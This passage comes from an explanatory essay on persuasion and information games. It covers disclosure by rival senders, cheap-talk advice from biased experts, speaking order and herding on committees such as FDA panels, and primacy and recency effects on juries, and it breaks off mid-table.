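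Ben must also have the photograph. Suppose the wall is worth 2 to Adam, the ditch 1 and the oak 0. If the true line is the ditch and the arbitrator follows her rule, Adam gains by claiming the wall whenever the chance that Ben can refute him is below one half. If the true line is the oak, Adam loses nothing by lying, so he lies unless Ben is certain to have the photograph. A sensible arbitrator would then stop accepting a claim just because Ben has not refuted it.

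### When the other side may have the same report

In Hu and Sobel's model, all the senders have the same facts, so any sender who wants more disclosed can disclose it himself. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a similar result by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986), who showed that if messages are verifiable and some sender always wants the true state known, full revelation is the only equilibrium.

This changes when the other side only *may* have the facts. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, consider two senders who might each hold a copy of the same report. In the forensic example, the prosecutor's cut-off depends on who else might have one:

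| Who else may speak | The prosecutor shows a report above |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% |
| A second prosecutor, with an even chance of having the same report | 33% |
| A defence lawyer, with an even chance of having the same report | 50% |

Silence looks worse for the prosecution when a second prosecutor is also silent, because it is less likely that neither of them has the report. If the other speaker is a defence lawyer, silence looks better for the prosecution, because the lawyer may be hiding a report that points to guilt. The prosecutor therefore hides more evidence of innocence than he would alone, and the lawyer likewise hides more evidence of guilt.

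Kartik and colleagues prove that this happens whenever two senders with opposite aims may hold the same evidence and can disclose it for free. They infer that some decision-makers would do better to hear either sender alone, but the judge in the forensic example learns more from the pair. The prosecutor no longer shows reports between 41% and 50%, but the lawyer does, and he is just as likely to have a copy. The lawyer also shows reports below 41%, which the prosecutor alone would always hide. The judge could lose by adding the lawyer only if he were less likely than the prosecutor to have the report.

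Whether the two sides speak at once or in turn makes no difference here. An advocate's disclosure of the report matters only if the other side has withheld it, and each advocate can plan for that case in advance.

### When each speaker has his own evidence

If the defence lawyer has a different piece of evidence, such as a witness statement, he can't show the judge the prosecutor's missing report, only something else that bears on guilt. Kartik and colleagues (2026) study this case, assuming that once we know whether the defendant is guilty, neither piece of evidence helps to predict the other.

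If disclosure and concealment are both free, the prosecutor's cut-off stays at 41% regardless of who else speaks. The judge ends with a higher belief if she starts from a higher one, whatever the other evidence is, so the prosecutor uses his own contribution to raise her belief as much as he can. The judge gains from hearing the lawyer, but only because of what the lawyer himself discloses.

Costs change this because they leave the sender and the receiver with different beliefs when the sender stays silent. Kartik and colleagues apply their earlier theorem that if two people disagree, each expects new information, on average, to bring the other's belief closer to his own. A sender who thinks the receiver is too pessimistic therefore expects other people's evidence to help him, even if those people want to harm him.

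Suppose a drug manufacturer has run a trial that is equally likely to go well or badly. The drug has an 80% chance of working if the result is good and a 20% chance if it is bad, so the regulator starts at 50%. The manufacturer's payoff is her final probability that the drug works, minus 0.5 if he publishes, perhaps because publication would reveal a trade secret. If he is the only source, he publishes a good result and gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If he stayed silent, the regulator would infer that the result was bad, and he would get only 0.2.

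Now suppose a university scientist will also study the drug and publish what she finds. One time in five, she finds out for certain whether it works, and otherwise she learns nothing. A manufacturer with a good result who stays silent now expects the regulator to end at 0.2 in four cases out of five. In the fifth, the scientist publishes the truth, which he thinks is worth 0.8 on average. His average from silence is therefore 0.32, more than the 0.3 he gets by publishing, so he stays silent.

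The regulator would have judged the drug correctly in 80 cases out of 100 with the manufacturer alone. With the scientist as well, she is right in only 60, the 20 where the scientist succeeds and half of the rest. (The manufacturer alone might also never publish, if the regulator drew no conclusion from his silence. The comparison uses the equilibrium that is better for her.)

Kartik and colleagues find that an extra sender can harm the receiver in this way even if the two senders want opposite things. The manufacturer expects any further information to correct the regulator's pessimism, so he would reason the same way about a competitor who hoped the drug would fail. The harm therefore doesn't come from free-riding, in which one sender leaves a shared task to another.

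Penalties for concealment have the opposite effect. Each sender's disclosure encourages the other's, and the receiver always gains from an extra sender. The US road safety regulator imposed such a penalty in 2015, when it fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Suppose the drug manufacturer has a trial that puts the drug's chances at 40%, while silence would leave the regulator at 50% because many manufacturers have no trial. If the expected penalty for hiding the trial is equivalent to losing 10 percentage points of the regulator's belief, he is indifferent. If he stays silent, the scientist's work would lower the regulator's average belief to 48%. Silence would then be worth only 38% to him after the penalty, so he prefers to publish.

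Kartik and colleagues therefore expect more sources to help where the law punishes suppression, as when prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused. They think extra sources may backfire where disclosure is expensive, as in much civil litigation. Their view qualifies an older argument for adversarial trials by Hyun Song Shin (1998), who showed that two adversaries with independent evidence always generate more information than a single piece of evidence that the judge observes directly.

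These results assume that every percentage point of the receiver's belief is worth the same to the sender. That assumption may fit a company whose share price follows investors' beliefs, but it doesn't fit a prosecutor who only needs to get the judge past 50%. The 2019 paper shows that some other payoffs can reverse the effects of costs.

### The first and the second reporter

Kartik and colleagues let the senders report in turn, with the first report made public before the second sender decides what to disclose. If disclosure is costly, the first sender discloses less when the second is more likely to have evidence. If concealment is costly, he discloses more, so the receiver is always better off than if she heard only him.

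The second reporter doesn't have to predict a later report, so he faces the same problem as a lone sender, except that the receiver's starting belief depends on the first report. He can save the cost of publishing if that report has already done enough to persuade the receiver. Suppose the manufacturer speaks second, again with a good result that costs 0.5 to publish. If the first report has left the regulator at 50%, publishing moves her to 80%, while silence, which she takes for bad news, moves her to 20%. The gain of 0.6 is worth the cost. If the first report has already moved her to 90%, publishing takes her to 97% and silence to 69%, so he withholds his result because the gain is only 0.28.

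A sender who speaks second can see whether his evidence is still worth the expense of disclosing, so he may withhold evidence from the receiver that he would have disclosed if both senders had spoken at the same time. Kartik and colleagues find that neither procedure is always better for the receiver.

When disclosure and concealment are free and the reporters have separate evidence, the order of speaking makes no difference to what the receiver learns. The first reporter uses the same cut-off as if he were alone. The second reporter shows the same evidence as he would alone, because a document is worth showing whenever it is better news for him than silence, whatever the receiver believed beforehand. Kartik and colleagues note that his cut-off depends on the first report and may be higher or lower on average than if he were alone. This cut-off is a belief that already includes the first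 report, so it can change even though the evidence he shows does not.

Whether a later speaker can expose an omission depends on what he knows. The Harvard economists worked from the same admissions data, so each could run the analysis that the other had left out. If two companies have separate laboratories, one may cast doubt on the other's product in reply, but it can't reveal a trial that only the other has seen.

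### Do people draw the right conclusion from silence?

In experiments, unravelling usually stops early. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information unraveling and limited depth of reasoning*, tested whether it stops because unravelling requires people to predict what others will do. Participants played workers with different levels of productivity. Workers who revealed their productivity earned that amount minus a fee, while those who concealed it earned the average productivity of everyone who concealed. In equilibrium, all but the least productive should reveal.

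In one version, the participants chose simultaneously. In another, they had five minutes to decide, could see the others' current choices on a screen, and could change their own as often as they liked. Only the final choices counted, and any last-second change extended the time limit. Both the visible choices and a lower fee increased disclosure, although one of the two effects was only weakly significant. With both together, the disclosure rate was 95%. In an earlier experiment by the same team, in which choices were simultaneous, the rate was just over 50%, compared with a theoretical prediction of 83%.

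This supports letting people see what others have disclosed before they decide. It doesn't test refutation, because no worker could reveal another's productivity and there was no human receiver to persuade, since a computer set the wages.

Human receivers tend to be too trusting. Benndorf and colleagues cite an experiment by Jin and others (2021) in which receivers weren't suspicious enough of senders who disclosed nothing, so senders could get away with hiding unfavourable facts. Feedback brought play closer to the equilibrium. An opponent with the same facts should be especially useful to such receivers, because he can produce the missing document and they don't have to infer anything from its absence. But in an experiment by Penczynski and Zhang (2018), buyers weren't sceptical enough of silent sellers, and competition between sellers made this worse. Relying on a rival to fill the gaps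 is reasonable only if he knows the missing facts as well as his own.

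## Does a rebuttal help when no claim can be checked?

When two advisers contradict each other in cheap talk, all the receiver has to go on is what each of them wants.

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan study advice that can't be checked in *A model of expertise* (2001). Two experts know a number, the state, that the decision-maker doesn't. She wants her action to match the state, while each expert wants it to be higher or lower by a known amount, his *bias*. The second expert hears the first expert's advice before giving his own.

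Suppose a council wants a flood wall exactly as high as the next flood, which is equally likely to reach any height from 0 to 100 cm. A builder wants the wall higher, and a hotelier who would lose his view wants it lower. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the wall's actual height and the height that party wants.

### One adviser, or two who lean the same way

A builder with a bias of 2.5 cm and no rival would add 2.5 cm to the truth if the council believed every number he gave, so it can't believe precise numbers. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such an adviser can convey only a range. Here the most informative equilibrium has four ranges, and the council builds to the middle of the one he names. At a flood of 30 cm, where two ranges meet, he wants a wall of 32.5 cm. That is halfway between the 20 and 45 cm walls he could get, so he has no reason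 to name the wrong range. The ranges must widen as the flood gets higher, or he would claim the next one up. With a bias of 25 cm or more, he can convey nothing.

Krishna and Morgan's 1999 draft has an example with this adviser and a second one who speaks after him and wants the wall 11.1 cm too high. On the scale of the flood wall, it compares with the first adviser alone as follows:

| | First adviser alone | An equilibrium with both |
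|---|---|---|
| Ranges (cm) | 0–10, 10–30, 30–60, 60–100 | 0–0.6, 0.6–12.2, 12.2–33.9, 33.9–100 |
| Walls (cm) | 5, 20, 45, 80 | 0.3, 6.4, 23.1, 66.9 |
| Typical error (root mean square) | 9.1 cm | 15.8 cm |

The second adviser marks the boundary at 33.9 cm. Because his bias is larger, he is willing to separate the top two ranges only if the upper one is far wider. Krishna and Morgan prove that the council can do no better than to ignore him and go back to the ranges on the left. Before anyone knows the height of the flood, even the second adviser would rather the council heard only the first.

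Full revelation fails because the second adviser has no reason to correct a small overstatement by the first. Suppose the council expects the truth, and the first adviser overstates the flood by 2 cm. The second also wants a higher wall, so he prefers this claim to an honest one. If he would gain nothing by challenging an honest claim, he gains nothing by challenging this one, and the council believes the overstatement.

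### A reply from the other side

Now suppose the builder and the hotelier have biases of 10 cm in opposite directions, and each speaks once, with the builder going first. The hotelier would like to correct an exaggeration, but he would also like to contradict an honest report. The council therefore has to ignore any reply that would serve him even if the builder had been honest.

Suppose the flood will reach 50 cm, the builder wants a wall of 60 cm and the hotelier wants one of 40 cm. If the builder honestly claims 50 cm, the hotelier gains nothing by getting that cut by 20 cm or more, because a wall of 30 cm is as far from what he wants as one of 50 cm. The council can therefore safely believe him when he argues for a cut of that size, and ignore smaller ones. If the builder claims 55 cm instead, the hotelier can get a wall of 35 cm, which is only 5 cm from what he wants. That is 25 cm lower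 than the builder wants, while an honest claim would have led to a wall only 10 cm too low.

This threat works only if the claim is high enough to leave room for the cut. Suppose the flood will reach only 5 cm and the builder claims 15 cm. The council can't cut the wall by 20 cm. It can't allow a smaller cut either, because the hotelier would use it when the flood really was 15 cm. So the builder's lie succeeds. If the hotelier spoke first instead, he could understate floods close to 100 cm, because the builder would have no room to raise the wall in reply. Krishna and Morgan therefore find that no equilibrium with one turn each reveals everything. When biases are opposed, the problem arises because the state, here the flood height, has limits. Miura (2012), in *Strategic Communication Games*, describes how Krishna and Morgan's rule of ignoring self-serving replies gives full revelation if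 the state can be any number.

Even a reply that works only some of the time can be valuable. If both biases are 30 cm, neither adviser alone could tell the council anything useful. If the hotelier can reply to the builder, the council can believe any claim of 60 cm or more unless the hotelier replies with a figure at least 60 cm lower, so it builds exactly the right wall for floods above 60 cm. For lower floods, the builder says only "below 60" and the council builds 30 cm.

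The 1999 draft adds that two extremists reveal nothing, whether consulted together or separately, and that consulting an extremist last doesn't help. A hotelier who wanted the wall 50 cm too low would prefer no wall to one of the right height, whatever the size of the flood. So if the council let him cut the wall to nothing, he would do it even after honest claims.

### What the third turn adds

In an extended debate, where the first expert may answer the second, Krishna and Morgan find that experts with opposite biases can reveal everything. For the builder and the hotelier, with biases of 10 cm again, these rules are enough:

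| The builder opens with | The hotelier's reply | The builder's rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| A height of 50 cm or more | He accepts it or names one at least 20 cm lower, and the council builds that | The council ignores it |
| "Below 50 cm" | He names a height, and if it is 50 cm or more, the council builds that | If the hotelier named less than 50 cm, the builder accepts it or names a height at least 20 cm higher |

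Suppose the flood will reach 30 cm. The builder says "below 50", the hotelier says 30, and the builder accepts. If the hotelier said 25 instead, the builder could have the wall raised to 45 cm, close to the 40 cm he wants. The hotelier wants 20 cm, so he is better off telling the truth.

If the builder opens with a false claim about which half of the scale the flood is in, he also ends up with a lower wall than if he had been honest. If he claimed 52 cm, the hotelier would cut it to 20 cm, which is exactly what the hotelier wants. If the flood will reach 70 cm and the builder says "below 50", the hotelier names 60 cm and gets it.

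The hotelier deters the builder from lying about high floods, where there is room to cut the wall, and the builder deters the hotelier from lying about low ones, where there is room to raise it. The opening turn settles which of them will make the precise claim and which will check it. Without that turn, the hotelier could understate floods above 80 cm, and without the rebuttal, the builder could overstate floods below 20 cm. In equilibrium, the builder uses the rebuttal only to agree.

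When opposed advisers can run any test for free, by contrast, one turn each is enough, because the receiver believes a test result whichever adviser ran it. With cheap talk, where claims can't be checked, she believes a claim only if someone who could have punished a lie has not disputed it. A single speaking order may allow that punishment in some states but not in others.

These rules work only if the two biases add up to no more than 50 cm, half the range of possible floods. Otherwise no dividing line leaves enough room for both the cuts and the rises.

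A rebuttal also doesn't guarantee the truth. The rules in the table describe what the council believes after each exchange, not what it has promised to do, and different beliefs give different equilibria. Krishna and Morgan point out that there is always an equilibrium in which the decision-maker ignores everybody and the experts, knowing this, say nothing meaningful. In Wu's trial, the prosecutor could prove guilt or innocence whatever the judge expected of him. The builder can't prove anything, so I read the result as showing what a rebuttal can achieve, not what it would necessarily achieve with a real council.

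### Sealed letters and honest mistakes

The council could avoid the extra turn by asking both advisers for sealed letters. If they name the same height, it builds to that height. If the builder writes 60 cm and the hotelier 50 cm, it builds 30 cm. This punishes whichever of them lied, because the builder would prefer 50 cm to 30 cm if 50 was the truth, and the hotelier would prefer 60 cm to 30 cm if 60 was. Full revelation is easier this way because the second speaker doesn't have to want to carry out the punishment. Even two builders would tell the truth if the council built nothing whenever they disagreed. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) find that simultaneous talk can still fail if the possible states are limited and the biases are large and point in dissimilar directions. Economists also regard these equilibria as fragile, because a council that reads 60 and 50 has to act as if the flood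 will reach 30 cm, a figure neither adviser gave, and because two honest advisers who measured the river slightly differently would trigger the punishment.

Small errors damage the sequential version too. Suppose the flood will reach 50 cm and the builder honestly measures 51. The hotelier can then get a 31 cm wall by demanding a 20 cm cut. That is 9 cm from his ideal, whereas a 51 cm wall is 11 cm from it, so he demands the cut. An error of 1 cm has left the wall 19 cm too low. If such errors were common, the council would learn that a demand for a 20 cm cut usually means that the builder was almost right. It would stop believing the hotelier, and the builder could exaggerate again.

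Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Robust Almost Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multi-Sender Cheap Talk*, look for equilibria that survive imperfect observation. If the range of possible states is large enough, some of these equilibria come arbitrarily close to full revelation as the errors shrink. One round of talk is enough if each sender usually observes the state exactly and is occasionally wrong. If every sender's measurement is always slightly off, their construction uses two rounds. A second round may therefore help even senders who are trying to describe the same state but can't quite agree on it.

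The council also has to know the advisers' biases to decide how large a cut to believe. Ming Li's *Advice from Multiple Experts* analyses an example where each expert's bias is private. Two experts are still better than one there. Simultaneous advice is the most efficient, followed by advice in turn, and then by a hierarchy in which the second expert can only block the first one's message or let it through. An example in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) shows that simultaneous reports can also do better when advisers care about seeming expert.

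### Advice about more than one thing

Most decisions have several parts, so advisers can concede on one part to gain on another. Miura's thesis gives the example of taxes on whiskey and wine. Two experts may disagree about whether alcohol taxes as a whole should be higher or lower, yet both prefer a higher tax on whiskey and a lower one on wine than would be best for society.

Suppose the first expert wants the whiskey tax 3 points above its best level and the wine tax 1 point below its best level. The second wants whiskey 1 point above and wine 3 points below. If the minister learned the truth, each expert would be about 3.2 points from his ideal. If the first expert instead overstates the best whiskey tax by 1 point and understates the best wine tax by 1 point, and the minister believes him, each expert is 2 points from his ideal, so the second has no reason to object.

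Ignoring self-serving replies can therefore fail in two dimensions even if the experts' biases are opposed, because a reply that passes the test may be part of such a compromise. *Multidimensional cheap talk with sequential messages* (Miura, 2014) further restricts which replies the receiver believes, and shows that two experts speaking in turn can then reveal everything if their biases are opposed. *Sequential cheap talks* (Kawai, 2015) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for full revelation when two senders speak in turn about several dimensions.

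With squared losses and no limit on the possible states, whether full revelation is possible depends on the angle between the two experts' biases, each drawn as an arrow from the best policy to the one that expert wants. Full revelation is possible if the angle is more than 90 degrees but not if it is less, because the first expert can then make both experts better off by shifting his claim slightly along the second's arrow.

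The experts' interests can still overlap in that case. Suppose the second expert now wants a whiskey tax 3 points below the best level and a wine tax 1 point below. Both experts still want a lower wine tax, so the first may try understating the best wine tax by 1 point. Each would then be 3 points from his ideal instead of 3.2.

To stop this, the minister believes a reply only if it moves the taxes directly against the first expert's bias, and by a large enough amount. The smallest such reply lowers the whiskey tax by 4.8 points and raises the wine tax by 1.6. After an honest claim, this reply would leave the second expert 3.2 points from his ideal, the same distance as if he hadn't replied. After the false claim, it leaves him only 2.4 points away, so he abandons the compromise and replies. The first expert then ends up about 8 points from his own ideal. As in the flood wall example, the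 first expert is honest because the second would gain by replying to a lie, and the minister only has to choose which replies to believe.

Experts who speak simultaneously can reveal everything with less conflict between their biases than experts who speak in turn. Miura reports a 2002 result by Marco Battaglini that two experts can reveal everything about a two-dimensional state unless their biases point in exactly the same direction. The receiver relies on each expert for only one dimension, chosen so that the expert has no reason to lie about it. This method generally fails when the experts speak in turn, because the second can adjust his message to what the first has said.

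In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested a simple version of Battaglini's idea in the laboratory, with two possible values on each of two dimensions. Receivers got more information from two senders than from one. How much they got depended partly on whether a sender's interests matched the receiver's on a given dimension, and partly on how many different messages the senders could use.

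## Who should speak first in a committee?

So far the advisers have each wanted to sway the decision their own way. Members of a medical panel or a bench of judges may instead all want the right answer, or may mainly want to look competent. On such a committee, a member who speaks late may repeat what he has heard instead of adding what he knows.

*Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) studies committee members who care only about their reputations. Each member has a private clue about a yes-or-no question. Everybody knows how reliable each member's clues tend to be, but no member can prove what his own clue was, so their statements are cheap talk. Each member speaks once, the decision-maker chooses, and then the truth comes out. A member's reputation improves if his statement turns out to be right.

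### How a member comes to hide what he knows

Suppose a health minister asks two reviewers whether a drug is safe, and everyone initially puts the chance that it is at 50%. The senior reviewer reads the trial data correctly 80% of the time, and the junior reviewer 60% of the time. The senior reviewer speaks first and says the drug is safe, which raises everyone's estimate to 80%.

The senior adviser has called a drug safe, but the junior's own reading of the evidence is that it is unsafe. Of 100 drugs that the senior calls safe, 80 are safe. The junior would misread 32 of those as unsafe and correctly read 12 of the other 20 as unsafe, so the chance that this drug is safe is 32 in 44, or 73%. If he said "unsafe", he would expect to look wrong almost three times in four, so he says "safe". He would have said the same after a favourable reading, so the minister learns nothing from him.

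Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the minister can learn from such a member only if the belief before his turn is no further from 50% than his reliability is. For the junior, that means a belief between 40% and 60%. If the junior speaks first, he reveals his reading and moves the belief to 40% or 60%, where the senior is still willing to contradict him.

The junior can stay quiet about his own reading without being dishonest. If someone asks him whether the drug is safe after he has heard the senior, "probably" is his sincere answer. A member who cared only about making the right decision would gladly add that his own reading had pointed the other way. The chair can solve the problem with such members by asking what they found instead of what they conclude, but if members worry about how they look, she has to think about the order in which they speak.

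### Why juniors often go first

With two reviewers and an even prior, a yes-or-no decision comes out the same even if the junior copies the senior, because the senior's reading outweighs the junior's anyway. Copying does harm only when there are at least three reviewers.

Suppose three reviewers advise a minister on whether a drug is safe, and they are right 65%, 70% and 75% of the time. If the best reviewer speaks first, the other two copy him, and the minister is right 75% of the time. But when the other two privately agree with each other, their combined judgment is more reliable than his. If he says "safe" and both of them privately disagree, the chance that the drug is safe is 41%, while the minister still thinks it is 75%.

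If the advisers speak in order from least to most able, the second is willing to contradict the first. The third copies the first two only if they agree, and in that case his own reading couldn't have changed the decision. The minister is now right 78.5% of the time, as often as if she had seen all three readings herself.

### When juniors silence a senior

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this rule can fail with four members. In their example, A is right 62.5% of the time, B 64.3%, C 73.5% and D 83.3%. Suppose the first three have each read the data as "safe" and D has read it as "unsafe". The minister's belief that the drug is safe then develops like this:

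| | Order A, B, C, D | Order A, B, D, C |
|---|---|---|
| After A | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| After B | 75% | 75% |
| After the third speaker | 75% (C would say "safe" anyway) | 37.5% |
| After the fourth speaker | 37.5% | 62.5% |

All four readings together make it 62.5% likely that the drug is safe, so the minister should approve it, but she rejects it if the juniors speak first. A and B have pushed the belief just past the point where C would contradict them, so the minister gives his agreement no weight when D disagrees. In this example, the junior-first order makes her right 83.3% of the time, no more often than if she had listened only to D. If C speaks last instead, she is right 85.3% of the time.

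This suggests a modified rule, in which the chair hears members from least to most able but leaves anyone who might only copy earlier speakers until the end. The modified rule fails in some other committees. With four members and an even prior, some order always works, but which one depends on exactly how able the members are, and few chairs could tell a reviewer who is right 73.5% of the time from one who is right 75% of the time.

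With five or more members of similar ability, there may be no speaking order that stops them from copying each other. In a committee of five, once the first two agree, the other three copy them, even if all three read the data the other way. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that replacing a member with a slightly better one can make the committee's decisions worse, even if the chair then picks the best order for the new group.

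A chair can do somewhat better by choosing each speaker based on what earlier speakers said. If everyone so far has called the drug safe, she might turn to a member known to be slightly reluctant to approve drugs. His bias offsets the majority's influence, so he may still reveal what he read. An extreme opponent would not help, because he would object regardless of what he had read.

### Judges and officers

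The idea of hearing juniors first is ancient. In *Tractate Sanhedrin*, Danby (1919) translates the rules of the Mishnah, the early rabbinic law code, for courts of 23 judges in capital cases. The junior members, who sat at the side, gave their opinions first. The Tosefta, a companion collection, explains that this order was meant to stop them from basing their opinions on those of others. In non-capital cases, which three judges could try, the eldest spoke first.

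Ottaviani and Sørensen quote a passage in the Talmud that bases the rule that junior judges speak first on a verse. The passage takes the verse to forbid a judge to speak against the chief judge. A junior judge who took this seriously could disagree freely only if he spoke first, so reputation doesn't seem to have been the main reason for the rule.

American courts-martial had a similar rule. According to the opinion in *United States v. Greene*, their members could vote aloud before 1920, beginning with the "youngest in commission", so that senior officers would not unduly influence junior ones. Military law now requires a secret written ballot. This hides a junior officer's vote from his superiors, who would still hear it if he voted aloud first.

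The US Supreme Court does the opposite in its private conference. As a new chief justice, John Roberts stated his own views first and then called on the others in order of seniority, as Greenhouse reported in *Advice to the Chief Justice*. According to a reference work cited by Ottaviani and Sørensen, the justices used to vote in reverse order of seniority after this discussion, reportedly to spare the juniors pressure from long-serving colleagues. That can't have helped much, because each junior had already heard every senior colleague and stated his own view. More recently, a justice's opening comments have usually indicated his vote, so a separate vote is unnecessary.

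Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that Supreme Court justices may care about their reputations in the way their model assumes. But the model fits the Court only loosely, because the justices have life tenure and all read the same briefs, and no later event shows who was right about the law. Speaking in order of seniority may therefore do less harm on the Court than on a drug panel.

### What changed when the FDA stopped voting in turn

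The US Food and Drug Administration asks panels of outside experts for advice on difficult applications. Until August 2007, members voted aloud and gave their reasons one after another. Since then, they have voted at the same time by pressing electronic buttons and explained their votes afterwards.

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analyse 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. The panels were unanimous on 48% of questions when they voted in turn and on 29% when they voted simultaneously. The simultaneous votes came later, and those questions may have been harder, so Newham and Midjord also use the exact sequence of votes. Members voted in the order in which they sat, which was unrelated to their education or to whether they were regular members, so if their votes depend on who happened to vote before them, they are probably copying.

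They estimate that about half the members took earlier votes into account. In their simulations, about 9% of the votes cast in turn differed from how the member would have voted alone. Temporary members were more easily influenced than regular ones. The 9% figure depends on a model in which each member either ignores earlier votes or combines them with his own information, and real members may do something in between. Still, some members were clearly aware that going first was different. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the doctor whom the chairman asked to start replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

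The new rule may also have changed what members said before they voted. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, by Chan and Markou, studies the transcripts of 563 FDA meetings from 1999 to 2016. They argue that a member who expects to hear other people's votes and reasons before voting has less need to question them during the discussion. They measure how broad a discussion was by representing each word as a point in space, with words of similar meaning close together, and calculating how widely the points are spread.

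By this measure, discussions became broader after the change. Speaking time became more equal, and the share of questions that members put to a colleague by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. After adjusting for differences between products and panels, Chan and Markou estimate that the chance of a unanimous vote fell from 44.5% to 32.1%, and they attribute just over half of this fall to broader discussion. But every panel switched on the same day, so there is no comparison group. Because discussions broadened when the voting changed, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the fall.

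Chan and Markou also find that the panels' recommendations improved after the rule changed. Of the drugs that the panels recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of the 70 considered under the old rule were later withdrawn or discontinued, compared with 5 of the 145 considered under the new one. The panels hadn't become stricter, since they recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it. This is encouraging, but the comparison depends on only eleven withdrawn or discontinued drugs, and there had been less time for problems to emerge with the newer drugs.

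*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* looks at split votes on a panel for heart and circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. This doesn't fit the idea that late speakers mostly copy earlier ones, which would put them in the majority more often. Newham and Midjord, who cover many more panels, find no clear tendency either way. Ottaviani and Sørensen offer a possible reason for late dissent. A member who wants to look better than his colleagues gains little by agreeing with all of them, so he may gamble on the opposite answer.

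### When to collect opinions in writing

If each possibility seems equally likely at the outset, the minister can avoid the problem of speaking order by asking for signed, written opinions before anyone speaks. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that every member then reveals his reading.

Written opinions help more as the committee grows. Suppose every member is right 70% of the time. If they speak in turn, everyone starts copying the leading answer once it is two ahead, so the committee is never right more than about 84.5% of the time, however many members it has. With five members, the minister is right 84% of the time if they write down their opinions and 82% if they speak in turn. With 21 members, written opinions make her right about 97% of the time.

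Written opinions do less well if the prior is lopsided. Suppose the minister already thinks the drug is 70% likely to be safe, and her two reviewers are right 65% and 75% of the time. The weaker reviewer would write "safe" whatever he had found, so she can rely only on the stronger one and is right 75% of the time. If the stronger one speaks first and says "unsafe", her belief that the drug is safe drops to 44%, and the weaker one will now reveal what he found. This raises her success rate to 78.5%, so in this case the ablest member should speak first. The thesis *Information aggregation and the order of speech* likewise finds that with two career-minded experts, hearing the abler one first is generally better, and that letting them choose when to speak is better still.

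Speaking in turn can also help if members know how good they are. Suppose each of two reviewers is equally likely to be right 90% or 60% of the time, and only he knows which. If the minister starts out thinking both answers equally likely, a second opinion written without seeing the first doesn't help her, because a disagreement puts her back at 50%. If the second reviewer has heard the first, he is more likely to disagree when his own accuracy is 90%, so his disagreement is evidence that he is the more accurate kind of reviewer.

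The minister must also know who wrote what, so that she can give more weight to the more able members. She can't do this with a secret ballot that counts every vote equally. If one member is right 90% of the time and two are right 55% of the time, a majority of independent votes is right only 75% of the time. If the two weaker members copied the strong one, the majority would be right 90% of the time.

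A simultaneous vote can't undo any copying of opinions that happened during the discussion. FDA panel members vote by pressing buttons after a discussion that usually takes up most of a day, so they have already heard one another's views. To learn what each member thought independently, the chair would have to collect their opinions before the discussion starts.

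## Do listeners favour the first or the last thing they hear?

Most of the receivers so far have followed Bayes's rule, but real listeners may respond to the order of speaking itself. Psychologists call it a *primacy effect* when a case sways listeners more if they hear it first, and a *recency effect* when it sways them more if they hear it last.

Listeners sometimes favour the first thing they hear and sometimes the last. For example, research cited in *Learning about causal relations that change over time* found that people think better of someone when a description gives his good traits before his bad ones than when the order is reversed. But Lawson (1968), in *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion*, told lawyers that speaking first helps only under certain conditions.

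### The role of delay

In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell tested whether timing decides which effect appears. They edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer so that everything supporting the plaintiff formed one long block and everything supporting the other side formed another. Then they varied the delays. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* gives these results:

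| Delay between the two cases | Delay before the judgment | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Neither |
| None | One week | The side heard first |
| One week | None | The side heard last |

Forgetting seems to explain the last row. When a week separated the two cases, people remembered much more about the second. Forgetting can't explain the middle row, because both cases were about a week old by the time people judged. The first case may shape how people understand the second. If people judge immediately, the second case is slightly fresher, and the two advantages may cancel out, as in the top row. A week later that difference has gone, and only the first side's advantage would remain.

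*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* describes a similar pattern across several kinds of experiment. People favour the last item when they judge soon after hearing it (recency) and the first when they judge much later (primacy). So if a prosecutor takes two weeks to present his case, the defence takes the next two, and the jury then decides at once, the defence should benefit from going last. If a judge hears both sides in one morning and decides months later, going first may be better.

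### Mock juries

Laurens Walker, John Thibaut and Virginia Andreoli studied criminal trials in *Order of Presentation at Trial* (1972). They varied which side's evidence people saw first, and whether the arguments ran from weak to strong or the reverse. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, report a significant recency effect in three of that study's four conditions.

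Thibaut and Walker came to believe that recency effects are widespread in criminal trials. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, objected that earlier experiments had not simulated a courtroom adequately. She kept the structure of a criminal trial, varied the order of the witnesses and their testimony, and found a primacy effect instead, with the strongest witness statements having more effect on guilty verdicts when they came first.

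An older experiment by Chester Insko (1962) suggests that some apparent order effects may arise because only one speaker answers the other side's evidence. Mock jurors heard a statement from each side, which either dealt with the other side's evidence or ignored it. According to Engel and colleagues' summary, the second speaker had an advantage if only the second speaker dealt with the other side's evidence. The first speaker had an advantage if only the first did so, provided that the jurors knew from the start that the facts were in dispute. A second speaker may therefore benefit less from speaking last than from having the first speaker's evidence to answer.

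Engel and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 221 and 332 participants. Each participant acted as a juror in the trial of Hans, an employee accused of stealing money from his company's safe. Few people knew the access code, a confident witness placed Hans at the scene, and someone had seen a car there of the same uncommon type as his. But shortly after the theft, Hans was somewhere he could hardly have reached in time. Participants saw each piece of evidence only once.

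The second experiment compared three orders. Some participants also had to say, halfway through, which verdict they were leaning towards. For this group, Engel and colleagues estimate the following averages:

| Evidence in the first half | Leaned towards guilty halfway | Final estimate of the chance of guilt | Final guilty verdicts |
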